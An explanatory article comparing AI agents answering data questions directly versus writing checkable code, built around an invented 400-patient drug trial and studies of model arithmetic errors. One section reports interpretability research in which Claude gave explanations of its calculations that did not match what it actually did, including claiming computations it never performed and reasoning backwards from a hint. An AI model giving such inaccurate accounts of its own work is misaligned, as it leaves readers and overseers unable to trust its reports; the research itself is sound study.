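# When an AI agent should compute an answer itself and when it should write code that others can check

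## Two ways to get an answer from data

An AI agent can answer a question about a table of data in two ways. On the direct route, it reads the table and states the answer, as a person might after scanning a column. On the code route, it writes a short program, runs it on the table, and reports the result. Both routes can produce the same number, but they differ in how likely that number is to be right, how likely it is to be the same when someone asks again, and how much a second person can check. These differences matter most in science, where whoever reports a number has to be able to defend it.

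### The working vocabulary

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It works in tokens, which are short chunks of text. For Claude, Anthropic's model, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The model's context is the text it can use when it produces its next words: the question, any data someone has pasted or loaded, and everything the model has written so far.

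At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most probable tokens, and raising the temperature makes it pick less probable ones more often. Anthropic warns that even at a temperature of zero, identical inputs may produce different outputs.

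A language model on its own can only produce text, as OpenAI noted in *ChatGPT plugins*, its 2023 announcement of add-on tools for ChatGPT. Other software has to act on that text. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and its inputs in an agreed format, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's context. A code interpreter is a tool that runs programs, usually written in Python and usually in a sandbox, an environment with no access to the rest of the computer. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and acts on the results until it has an answer.

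### An invented trial

Suppose a file, trial.csv, holds one row for each of 400 patients in a trial of a blood-pressure drug. Half took the drug and half took a placebo. Each row gives the patient's group, the blood pressure before and after treatment (in millimetres of mercury, mmHg), and a note on side effects in the nurse's own words. Twenty-two patients, 14 on the drug and 8 on the placebo, never came back for the second reading, so that cell is blank. A few rows:

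| patient | group | before | after | note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 001 | drug | 152 | 141 | Dizzy on standing, first week only |
| 002 | placebo | 148 | 147 | No complaints |
| 003 | drug | 160 | | Moved away, no second visit |
| 004 | placebo | 155 | 149 | Headache. Denies dizziness |
| 005 | drug | 149 | 138 | Room spins when she gets up |

Someone asks two questions. What is the mean difference between the groups? And how many notes report dizziness?

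The question about the mean could refer to the second readings alone or to the change in each patient, and it doesn't specify how to handle the blanks. A sensible reading is to take every patient with both readings, subtract "before" from "after", average the changes within each group, and subtract the placebo average from the drug average. If pressure fell by an average of 9.4 mmHg on the drug and 3.1 mmHg on the placebo, the right answer is −6.3 mmHg.

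### The direct route

The whole file goes into the context along with the question. At around 120 characters a row, the file is roughly 14,000 tokens, which fits easily. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a capacity of up to a million tokens. The model then produces its answer token by token, either straight away or after some written reasoning.

Getting the mean difference this way takes 378 subtractions, two long sums, two divisions and a final subtraction. The model has to do each step without a calculator, either in its own text or in the internal computation that produces the text. Unless it writes out every step, nobody can tell which ones it did. It may well get the correct answer, −6.3, but if it got −6.8, the sentence reporting it would look just as good.

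The undated blog post *Why AI should write code, not do math* describes giving Claude some bank records and asking for total spending in 2024. Claude answered $980.93, but the correct total was $938.92. One anecdote doesn't measure how often models make such mistakes, but it does show that a reader can't tell from a total, even one given to the cent, whether it was actually calculated.

The dizziness question suits the direct route better. The model can recognise that "room spins when she gets up" describes dizziness and that "denies dizziness" means the patient reported none. But it still has to keep count across 400 notes, and it returns only a total unless the person asking also requests a list of the patients it counted.

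So when an agent computes an answer directly, the only record is the question, the answer, and perhaps some paragraphs of reasoning. A reader who doubts the −6.3 has little choice but to redo the analysis.

For a time, Microsoft offered this route within Excel. Its COPILOT function let users write a formula that sent a range of cells to a language model and put the reply in the grid. On its support page, Microsoft recommended the function for tasks such as summarising comments or tagging them by sentiment. It recommended ordinary formulas like SUM and AVERAGE for numerical work that needed accuracy or reproducibility, and warned that COPILOT's results might change on recalculation. Following that advice would have meant using different tools for the trial's two questions. The function never left preview, and Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) reported that Microsoft would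 switch it off on September 14, 2026.

### The code route

Here the file can stay on disk. The agent typically makes one tool call to look at the column names and the first few rows, and then writes a program along these lines:

```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_csv("trial.csv")
df["change"] = df["after"] - df["before"]
means = df.groupby("group")["change"].mean()

print(df["change"].count())
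print(round(means["drug"] - means["placebo"], 1))
print(df["note"].str.contains("dizz", case=False, na=False).sum())
```

The interpreter runs the program and prints three numbers: 378, −6.3 and 41. These go back into the context, and the model either writes its answer or writes more code. If the program had crashed, the error message would have gone back instead, and the model could have tried to fix it. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop formally. At every turn, the model samples new text and code, given the question and all earlier text, code and outputs. The interpreter then runs the code, and the model can use the output at the next turn.

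Sampling affects which program the model writes. Once the program exists, the model does none of the arithmetic, and anyone who runs the same program on the same file should get −6.3 again, provided the program draws no random numbers and the underlying software has not changed. The model can still copy the wrong number when it writes the result into a sentence.

Running code gives a reader much more information. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the documentation for Claude's interpreter, the record of a call contains the command that ran, its printed output, any error messages, a return code (zero for success) and references to the files that the command saved for the user. From the seven lines above, a reader can see that "difference" meant difference in change. The 378 shows that the library left 22 patients out of the average, as it does without warning when a value is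 blank.

The program's weakness is just as easy to see. It counts notes that contain the letters "dizz", so its total of 41 includes patient 004, who denied being dizzy, and misses patient 005, who described the room spinning. The program will return 41 every time, but 41 is the answer to a slightly different question from the one asked.

This record is lost unless someone saves it. Claude's code runs in a container, a temporary machine that Anthropic deletes 30 days after creating it. OpenAI's containers expire after 20 minutes without activity, according to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*.

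The two methods can also be combined. A program can send each of the 400 notes to a language model with the question "does this patient report dizziness?", save each reply next to its note, and then count the replies. Using the model adds judgement that a search for "dizz" lacks, and a reader can still look up the model's reply for patient 005.

### Where the code route came from

In 2022 the leading way to get a language model to solve an arithmetic problem was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasoned in words and did the arithmetic as it went. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL* (program-aided language models), noticed that models often broke a problem into the right steps and then got the arithmetic wrong. They showed Codex, an OpenAI coding model that has long been overtaken, a few worked examples with the steps in Python and the final answers left out, so that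 the answer had to come from running the program. One example asks how many vegetables there are in a list that also includes a chair, two tables and three fridges. The program lists the vegetables with their quantities and adds them up. The model still had to decide which items were vegetables, and the interpreter only did the adding.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, made the same split in the same month and reported an average gain of around 12% over chain of thought. They also let the model continue in words after the program had run. In one problem, the program calculates that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, and the model then has to convert that into a time of day. Gao and colleagues ran each program once, at the end, but noted that one could also run it piece by piece and feed the results back to the model, as today's agents do.

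Products followed within months. OpenAI announced a code interpreter for ChatGPT in March 2023 and opened it to subscribers as a beta that July (Datanami, *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’*, 2023). In June, Google's chatbot Bard began running code in the background whenever a question looked computational. Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023), in *Bard is getting better at logic and reasoning*, reported an improvement of about 30% on Google's internal test sets. They also cautioned that Bard might not include the code in its response. When the code is missing, the user has no more to check than if Bard had answered without running any.

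### Correct, repeatable, reviewable

People use the scientific terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" loosely. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent computational results from the same input data, steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. If a colleague runs the seven-line program on trial.csv and gets −6.3, that reproduces the result. Replicating it would take another trial with other patients.

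The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) notes that most people use "reproducibility" for repeating the same analysis on the same data, but some call this "replicability". The committee's definitions are more useful here because they specify what has to stay the same. The direct route has no code to keep the same, so asking the same model the same question again produces a new sample, not a rerun. A research-coding workshop by the University of California, Santa Barbara Library tells researchers that an analysis done by questioning a chatbot about uploaded data is not reproducible, and teaches them to ask for code instead.

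A reader wants an answer to be correct. They may also want it to be repeatable, so that asking again or rerunning the analysis gives the same answer, and reviewable, so that someone who wasn't involved can see how it was produced and find mistakes. An answer can easily have one of these properties without the others.

A direct answer of −6.3 is correct, but a reader has no way to know that. A program that fills the blank second readings with zeros treats 22 patients as if their blood pressure had dropped to zero. If those patients started at around 152, the program will put the difference between the groups near −10.3 on every run and on anyone's machine. That answer is badly wrong, even though it is perfectly repeatable. A reviewer can catch the error by reading the line of code that fills in the zeros.

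An answer can also be reviewable without code. If the model answers the dizziness question directly and lists the patient numbers it counted, a clinician can check the notes and disagree with particular entries, even though a second request might produce a slightly different list. The list is probably easier for the clinician to review than the program, since they may not read Python.

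## Why running code gives more accurate calculations

A language model that averages the blood pressures in a table without running code has to get hundreds of small steps right. An interpreter goes through the same steps and almost never makes a mistake. A 2026 experiment that separated writing a program from running it suggests that this reliability explains nearly all of code's advantage in calculation. The advantage has shrunk as models have improved, and it can disappear on messy tables.

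### How small errors add up

Suppose a model handles each row of trial.csv correctly with probability p, and mistakes on different rows are independent. The chance that it handles all n rows correctly is then pⁿ. If it makes one mistake per thousand rows on average, p is 0.999, and the chance that it handles all 400 rows of the file correctly is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.67. About a third of attempts would contain at least one mistake.

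| Accuracy per row | All 400 rows right | All 4,000 rows right | All 40,000 rows right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 67% | 1.8% | almost never |
| 99.99% | 96% | 67% | 1.8% |
| 99.999% | 99.6% | 96% | 67% |

If a table is ten times as long, a model must make a tenth as many mistakes per row to have the same chance of getting every row right. To get every row of a 400-row table right 99% of the time, the model could make only about one mistake in 40,000 rows.

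Some mistakes don't change the reported answer. In the trial, 186 patients on the drug have both readings, so misreading one patient's change by 10 mmHg moves the group's average by only 0.05 mmHg, which may disappear when the average is rounded. An error in adding up the changes can have a larger effect. If the hundreds digit of the drug group's total is off by one, the average moves by about 0.54 mmHg, enough to turn −6.3 into −6.8.

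When the model writes code, the number of rows hardly affects accuracy. The model writes the program once and the interpreter applies it to every row, so accuracy depends on whether the program is correct. A mistake in the program is repeated in every row it affects, as with the program that turned all 22 blank readings into zeros.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which is only partly true. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Every model that worked without code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most mistakes were of two kinds, which together made up 63% of GPT-5's mistakes and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a carrying mistake, the model carried a 1 from a column that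 added up to only 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. In an alignment mistake, it shifted one number sideways, as if 123,456 were 1,234,560.

If a sum has n of these borderline columns and the model makes a carrying mistake at each with probability q, it should avoid carrying mistakes altogether with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, counting how many each model got through before its first mistake. The prediction fitted several models well, Google's Gemma 3 27B best of all, though some models made mistakes less often than expected at the last column.

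The alignment mistakes depended on the length of the numbers, and GPT-5 was more accurate when that length was a multiple of three. This is probably because its software splits long numbers into tokens of three digits, and other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. A single misalignment makes most of the digits in the answer wrong, so the errors within one sum are far from independent.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this pattern. The Qwen model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, which makes them hard to spot by eye.

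Mistakes in reading a table probably cluster as well. A model that takes one blank reading for a zero is likely to do the same with the other 21. If a model misreads every row in one attempt out of a thousand and otherwise makes no mistakes, its accuracy per row is 99.9%, but it also gets the whole table right 99.9% of the time, not the 67% the formula gives. The formula can also be too optimistic, because accuracy per row may fall as the table grows. So 67% and 96% show how fast accuracy can drop with length, but they aren't forecasts for any particular model.

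Systematic errors also weaken the common remedy of asking a question several times and taking the most frequent answer. If the model tends to make the same mistake each time, its answers will agree and still be wrong.

### Writing a program, simulating it and running it

When a model uses a code interpreter instead of reasoning in words, it writes its method in code and the interpreter carries out the steps. Code might help because it forces the model to state its method exactly, or because the interpreter is more reliable than the model. An ordinary comparison of the two approaches doesn't separate these explanations.

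Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these explanations by adding a middle condition. In the first condition, the model had to reason in prose, with code forbidden. In the middle one, it had to write a Python program, work through the program in its own text, and give the answer it reached. In the last, the researchers ran the same program in Python.

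The test had 1,113 problems across 40 tasks whose answers software can check, including arithmetic, sorting, searching text, geometry, and finding routes through networks. Six models attempted each problem three times, which gave 20,034 sets of answers to compare. The models were Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and Mistral's Codestral and Mixtral 8x22B.

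| Method | What carries out the steps | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning in words | The model | 17.21% |
| Writing code and simulating it | The model | 17.37% |
| Writing code and running it | Python | 48.84% |

Switching from prose to simulated code made no detectable difference, with a gap of 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61). Running the code added 31.47 points (interval 29.20 to 33.71), and all six models gained at least 23 points from it.

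The gain varied with the task. On simple arithmetic, accuracy rose from 47% with simulation to 86% with Python. On a group of hard optimisation problems, including finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, it rose from 17% to 70%. On ten of the 40 tasks, no method produced a correct answer. Some of those tasks involved sorting, for which a correct program is easy to write, so the required answer format may have caused the failures. The ten tasks made up less than a tenth of the problems and lowered all three averages.

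### Where the 31 points come from

Tong and colleagues also split the gain into parts. Call a program good if it returns the right answer when Python runs it, and bad if it doesn't. Running the code fails exactly when the program is bad:

error when running = P(bad)

Simulating the code can fail in two ways. The program may be good, but the model slips while working through it. Let e be the share of good programs for which this happens. Or the program may be bad, and the model's answer is wrong too. Let r be the share of bad programs for which the model gives the right answer anyway, perhaps because it ignored its own program and worked from the question. Then:

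error when simulating = P(good) × e + P(bad) × (1 − r)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the extra error that comes from simulating:

extra error = P(good) × e − P(bad) × r

The first term is what simulation loses on good programs, and the second is what it rescues from bad ones. In the experiment, the loss was 33.08% of all cases and the rescue 1.61%. The difference is 31.47 points, which is the whole gap. The remaining shares follow by subtraction:

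| | Simulated answer right | Simulated answer wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program good | 15.76% | 33.08% | 48.84% |
| Program bad | 1.61% | 49.55% | 51.16% |
| Total | 17.37% | 82.63% | 100% |

Even when a model had written a good program, it worked through the program correctly only about a third of the time. When the program was bad, the model still reached the right answer in about 3% of cases. That figure probably overstates the model's ability to fix a bad program while working through it, since it includes answers reached without using the program.

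This experiment is good evidence that the gain comes from running the code. Changing only the notation did not change accuracy, but having Python run the identical program nearly tripled it.

Two further arguments in the same work are weaker. In one, the researchers had models translate programs back into prose and then answer the questions using that prose. Accuracy was not significantly different from accuracy with the models' original prose, which suggests that the programs contained the same useful information. But in a smaller follow-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 33% with the question alone, 56% with its original reasoning and at most 50% with a translation.

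The other argument is a proof that, for a simple kind of predictor, code can't be a worse notation than prose. The proof assumes that prose contains the same essential information as code, plus irrelevant variation in wording. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the measured comparison deserves more weight.

### How far the experiment reaches

Running the code still failed to produce the correct answer about half the time. An interpreter executes a program without checking whether it solves the problem, and 70% of the failures the researchers classified were programs that ran but returned a wrong answer. The rest crashed, contained invalid code or took too long.

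The setting also differs from ordinary data analysis. The problems came with exact inputs, so solving them didn't require interpreting blank cells or judging whether "room spins" counts as dizziness. Each program ran as first written, whereas an agent can read an error message and try again, which would probably widen the advantage of running code.

The biggest limitation is that none of the six models was among the strongest, even when the work came out. Tong and colleagues therefore tested two stronger models on a subset of 350 problems.

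| Model | Words | Simulated code | Executed code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 149 of 350 (42.6%) | 145 of 350 (41.4%) | 175 of 324 (54.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174 of 330 (52.7%) | 116 of 158 (73.4%) | 107 of 138 (77.5%) |

GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern with a smaller gap, about 13 points between simulating and running code. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures don't establish whether running code helps, because the number of replies scored differs enormously between methods. The scoring apparently left out replies that it couldn't parse. As scored, most of Opus's improvement seems to come from switching to code and little from running it. Counting every missing reply as wrong would give Opus 50% for words, 33% for simulated code and 31% for executed code, which reverses the order. The same adjustment gives GPT-5.4 43%, 41% and 50%, so running code still scores higher than simulating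 it.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, when it calculates. They built an approximate copy of the model out of parts called features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 9". They traced which features led to an answer, then tested the result by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

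Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, rather than working from right to left and carrying a 1 as children learn to do at school. One process estimates the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to "the sum is near 92". The other finds the exact last digit from what seems to be a memorised fact, like an entry in an addition table, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the estimate of 92 with the last digit of 5 gives 95.

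The researchers found the same "6 plus 9" feature active in different contexts, including a table of astronomical measurements and a list of journal citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year 1995 from the volume number. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, which suggests that the feature helps produce the number.

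The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it isn't the method they had traced. They checked the calculation in the same conversation and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions, and learned to do addition separately, through training that rewarded correct predictions.

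The evidence is limited because the approximate copy leaves out part of what the model does, and the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Haiku also answered without first writing out its reasoning, so the finding is about an explanation it gave afterwards.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hint. For the square root of 0.64, however, Claude's written reasoning matched what the researchers saw inside the model, including the step of taking the square root of 64.

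A model's written reasoning may not be a record of its calculation. If a model writes "I averaged the changes for the 378 patients with both readings and got −6.3", the sentence describes a sensible method but doesn't show that the model followed it. Reasoning that lists all 378 subtractions is more useful, because a reader can check each line and redo the sum. Even then, the final answer may not follow from the lines above it. With a program, the interpreter runs the instructions as written, so a reader can see exactly which ones produced the result.

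### Arithmetic in late 2026

On plain arithmetic, the best models are now nearly as accurate as a code interpreter. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems at the end of October 2026 and let most of them write long reasoning before answering. The table shows the four strongest models.

| Model | Sums of 10–100 digits (60 problems) | Sums of 300 digits (20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (20) | Products of 2- to 20-digit numbers (120) |
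| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |

This is a big improvement on the results from Bie and colleagues, in which most models already made some mistakes at 20 digits. Part of the difference comes from the instructions, since the earlier models had to write only the answer. Python's whole-number arithmetic would get all 220 right in a fraction of a second.

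The remaining mistakes can be hard to notice. Nine of Gemini's 13 errors were replies that hit the length limit, which a user would notice. But all seven errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete, normal-looking answers with between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

Claude Opus 5.5 got 17 of 20 thousand-digit sums right. If its errors are independent, its accuracy per digit is about 99.98% by the formula for accumulating errors. That predicts about 95% accuracy on 300-digit sums, and it got 19 of 20 right. Twenty problems per length is a small sample, though, which may be why GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better on the longer sums than on the shorter ones.

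Mohsenvand proved that when each step of a calculation can read the earlier steps, as in written reasoning, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers on longer problems. A model might pass every test up to some length and still fail on slightly longer problems.

The same work avoids the problem by limiting the model's input. Mohsenvand trained a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to do arithmetic on a sheet of digits while given only three cells at a time. Ordinary software moves the view and records the model's output. The model handles all 2,446 possible views correctly, so it can add and multiply numbers of any length without error as long as the surrounding software works. It got all 220 problems right. A neural network can therefore execute steps as reliably as an interpreter if each step is simple and separate enough, but ordinary written reasoning doesn't meet that condition.

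Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was far more accurate than the models without it. Its few errors occurred when it didn't use the interpreter or copied the result incorrectly.

### Tables, with and without code

Comparisons are harder to make with table questions because calculation is only part of the work. The model also has to find the right column and interpret both the entries and the question.

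When a question does depend on calculation, code is mostly more accurate in these results. *MATA* (2026) compared reasoning in words, writing programs and writing database queries across 20 models. In several of them, words worked better for checking facts and interpreting data, while both kinds of code worked better for complex arithmetic and totals. *TableRoute* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) found that models reading a whole table directly became less accurate as the table grew, most steeply for totals and arithmetic. In *Oolong* (2025), which tests models on totals over long texts, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 91% at 8,000 tokens to 62% at 128,000.

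Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) report the clearest result against code in *SciTaRC*. They wrote 371 questions about tables in scientific papers, mostly on AI, and left the tables in their original LaTeX typesetting code. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 69.3% correctly when it reasoned in words and only 36.1% when it had to write a program. GPT-5, reasoning in words, tied with one other model for the top score of 76.8%. Accuracy even fell more with programs than with words on the questions that needed the most calculation.

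The subtraction from the three-route experiment helps explain this. Running code beats reading directly only if the program is right and the model's own answer wrong more often than the reverse. In that experiment the inputs were tidy, and the models almost never reached a right answer when their program failed. On the *SciTaRC* questions, DeepSeek's programs failed 63.9% of the time. Its reasoning in words must have been right in at least 52% of those cases, even if it was also right every time a program was. Merged cells and irregular headings are hard for a program written in one go to handle, but a model can often read the table correctly despite them. An agent that inspects the table first and corrects its program after an error would probably do better than these programs did.

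A comparison on simpler tables also shows that each method solves questions the other misses. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) compared a program-writing system with Table-R1, a model that answers directly, on *WikiTQ*, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. Both systems answered 2,783 of the questions correctly. The program-writing system alone answered another 315, and Table-R1 alone another 768. On one of those 315 questions, Table-R1 had all the numbers it needed but gave an average of 918.67 instead of 922.

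Running code doesn't correct a misunderstanding of the question. In *TableRoute*, Wang and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers about tables too large to fit in a model's context, where the answer had to come from a program. In 52% of them, the first error was matching the question to the wrong column, value or condition. In a sample of DeepSeek's errors on the *SciTaRC* questions when it reasoned in words, 73% came from misunderstanding the question or the table, and 17% came from calculation.

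Models trained to write long reasoning before they answer have closed part of the gap on tables without using code. In *TeleTables* (2026), a multiple-choice test on tables from telecommunications documents, the best of these reasoning models answered 91% of the questions correctly. They stayed accurate on totals and averages, where models without that training tended to struggle.

An interpreter may help a language model about as much as reasoning does, with more efficient use of tokens. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* compared four ordinary models, each given an interpreter and a few practice problems, with their reasoning counterparts. Three of the four beat their counterparts on average over eight tasks, and they used tokens 10–81% more efficiently.

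Most of these table comparisons used models weaker than the best current ones, so the size of the gap on tables in late 2026 is uncertain. Judging by the arithmetic results, the best current models would probably get the mean difference in a 400-row file right most of the time without code. Their errors may well come from misreading a column or misunderstanding the question, which can also happen when they write code.

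## How to choose the route for a question

The best models now rarely slip in an average over 378 patients, so arithmetic alone can't decide between reading the data and writing a program. Four questions, asked in this order, settle most cases:

1. Can anyone state the rule exactly enough to program it? If not, a model or a person has to read the items and judge them.
2. How many rows or steps are involved? Beyond a handful, a program should do the counting and the arithmetic.
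3. What does a wrong answer cost, and who must check it? If an error would be expensive, or somebody else has to vouch for the number, code is worth writing even for a short calculation.
4. Does writing code cost more than it saves? If little hangs on the answer and the reader can check it at a glance, the model can simply answer.

This order keeps small savings from outweighing larger concerns. For example, a search for "dizz" takes almost no computation, but it is the wrong way to count dizzy patients.

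### Exact rules and long calculations

One way to test a rule is to imagine giving it to a clerk who has a calculator, no medical knowledge and nobody to ask. The clerk could work out the mean difference from the patients with both readings. But a clerk counting the notes that report dizziness would not know whether to count the patient who felt the room spin.

Some rules fail this test only because nobody has made a decision yet. "What is the mean difference?" doesn't specify what to do about the 22 missing second readings. Once someone decides to leave those patients out, the clerk can proceed, so the agent should either ask or state what it chose. Such a decision doesn't help with dizziness, because no list of phrases covers everything a nurse might write. For questions like this, the agent should use the mixed route, in which a program sends each note to a model, saves the replies and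 counts them.

A small table can still need a long calculation. One common way to put a margin of error on the −6.3 is to draw 378 patients at random from the 378, allowing repeats, and recompute the difference. Doing that 5,000 times takes nearly two million additions, which a few lines of code can do in seconds. A large file can rule out the direct route altogether, since 40,000 rows like those in trial.csv would be about 1.4 million tokens, more than fits in Claude's context.

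The choice also depends on the type of question. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about series of measurements, such as a pulse recorded every minute. When asked whether a series kept the same statistical behaviour throughout, models that read the raw numbers scored 28%, and models that wrote code without seeing the numbers scored 46%. The models that read the numbers were better at spotting outliers, scoring 74% against 65%. An extreme value is easy to see in a list, but testing for constant behaviour takes a lot of calculation.

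### What an unnoticed error costs

A rough formula brings the remaining considerations together:

expected loss = error rate × chance that nobody notices × cost of an unnoticed error + cost of the work

The numbers in this example are invented. Both routes give a wrong answer 2% of the time, and each unnoticed error costs $1,000. A reader who sees only the answer catches 10% of errors, while a reader who also has the program catches 60%. The work costs 1 cent on the direct route and 5 cents on the code route.

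direct route: 0.02 × 0.90 × 1,000 + 0.01 = 18.01

code route: 0.02 × 0.40 × 1,000 + 0.05 = 8.05

The two routes are equally accurate here. The code route's expected loss is less than half the other's only because readers catch more of its errors. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

| Assumption changed | Direct route | Code route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.01 | 8.05 |
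| Code is wrong only 1% of the time | 18.01 | 4.05 |
| The direct route is wrong only 0.5% of the time | 4.51 | 8.05 |
| The reader can't follow code and catches 10% either way | 18.01 | 18.05 |
| Nobody checks at all | 20.01 | 20.05 |
| An unnoticed error costs $2 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Accuracy and checkability are therefore separate reasons for writing code. The experiment that ran identical programs in Python and in the model's own text supports the accuracy reason, which weakens as models improve. Checkability would matter even if a model never made an arithmetic mistake, because it could still misread a column, fill in blanks with zeros or answer a different question from the one asked. With these numbers, the direct route would need an error rate below about 0.9%, less than half that of the code route, to make up for being harder to check.

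Access to the program and its output lets a reader find errors that a bare number would hide. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a study in which researchers planted two kinds of error in an AI agent's statements about data. In one kind, the code produced the right result but the agent described it wrongly. A reader can catch this by comparing the statement with the program's output. In the other, the code lacked a filter, so the calculation included records it should have left out. A reader can catch this by reading the program.

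The 60% is the least certain of the invented numbers because it depends so much on the reader. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested marketing and sales professionals on AI analyses of marketing data. The researchers explained the code in plain language, repeatedly warned that the AI often made mistakes, and asked participants to find them. They concluded that such users can't reliably verify these analyses on their own. Breaking the answers into separate steps and listing alternatives for each decision helped, but participants still often struggled. For readers like these, the table row with 10% on both routes may be more accurate, unless a colleague who can read code checks the work.

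The formula also leaves out the cost of checking. In the first row of the table, writing code is the better choice as long as checking the program costs less than $9.96 more than checking a bare answer. That difference buys only a few minutes of a statistician's time. If a wrong number could cost $1,000, a quick review may be all that is worth paying for, but a dosing decision or a published trial result would justify much more checking.

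### Reading some of the data before coding

A model that chooses code still has to examine the data, because it can only write a correct program if it knows what the columns contain, how the file marks missing values and which units it uses. For example, the seven-line program for trial.csv relies on the labels "drug" and "placebo". If one clinic had typed "Drug" with a capital letter, the library would have made a third group, and the program would have left those patients out of the comparison without warning.

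Rechtorík and colleagues also tested agents that could both see the raw numbers and run code on them. These agents did best overall.

| Questions and model | Numbers only | Code only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *TimeSeriesExam*, gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% |
| *TimeSeriesExam*, qwen3-next-80b | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% |
| *TSFU*, gpt-oss-120b | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% |

In one failure, an agent that couldn't see the numbers had to say how the period of a square wave changed. It wrote code to find where the values changed sign. The sign changes stopped halfway through the series, and the agent concluded that the wave had stopped, when the pattern had changed. Looking at the later values might have corrected that. Both models were open-weight models weaker than the best available, and every series was short enough to read whole, so the size of the benefit may differ in other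 settings.

The model can't read all of a long file, and the first five rows may look perfect when the problems start at row 250. It is better to start by printing the number of blanks in each column, the smallest and largest values, every distinct label and a random sample of rows, and then to plot the readings.

Models have become much better at reading such plots. Couch and Altman (2026), in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, secretly altered well-known datasets so that a plot would contradict what a model would predict. The best score rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 73% for one released in June 2026. Posit (2026), a data-science software company, ran a harder test that put subtler faults into ordinary-looking sessions. In one, a study site had filled in its missing cholesterol values, so that a few points lay exactly on a straight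 line. The best models scored 16%, although they reliably mentioned the same kinds of fault when Posit made them more obvious. They were less likely to notice a fault when they had added a fitted line to the plot, so it helps to ask for the raw points first. For now, a person should look at the plots as well.

### What stays out of the context

On the code route, only what the program prints enters the model's context, and the rest of the data can stay where it is. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, describes this for agents that get their data from tool servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems such as a company's file store or customer database. If an agent calls those systems one at a time, every result passes through its context. Copying the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one system to another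 sends it through the context twice, which can add 50,000 tokens. If the agent instead writes a program that calls the same systems, the program can filter a 10,000-row spreadsheet and print only five rows.

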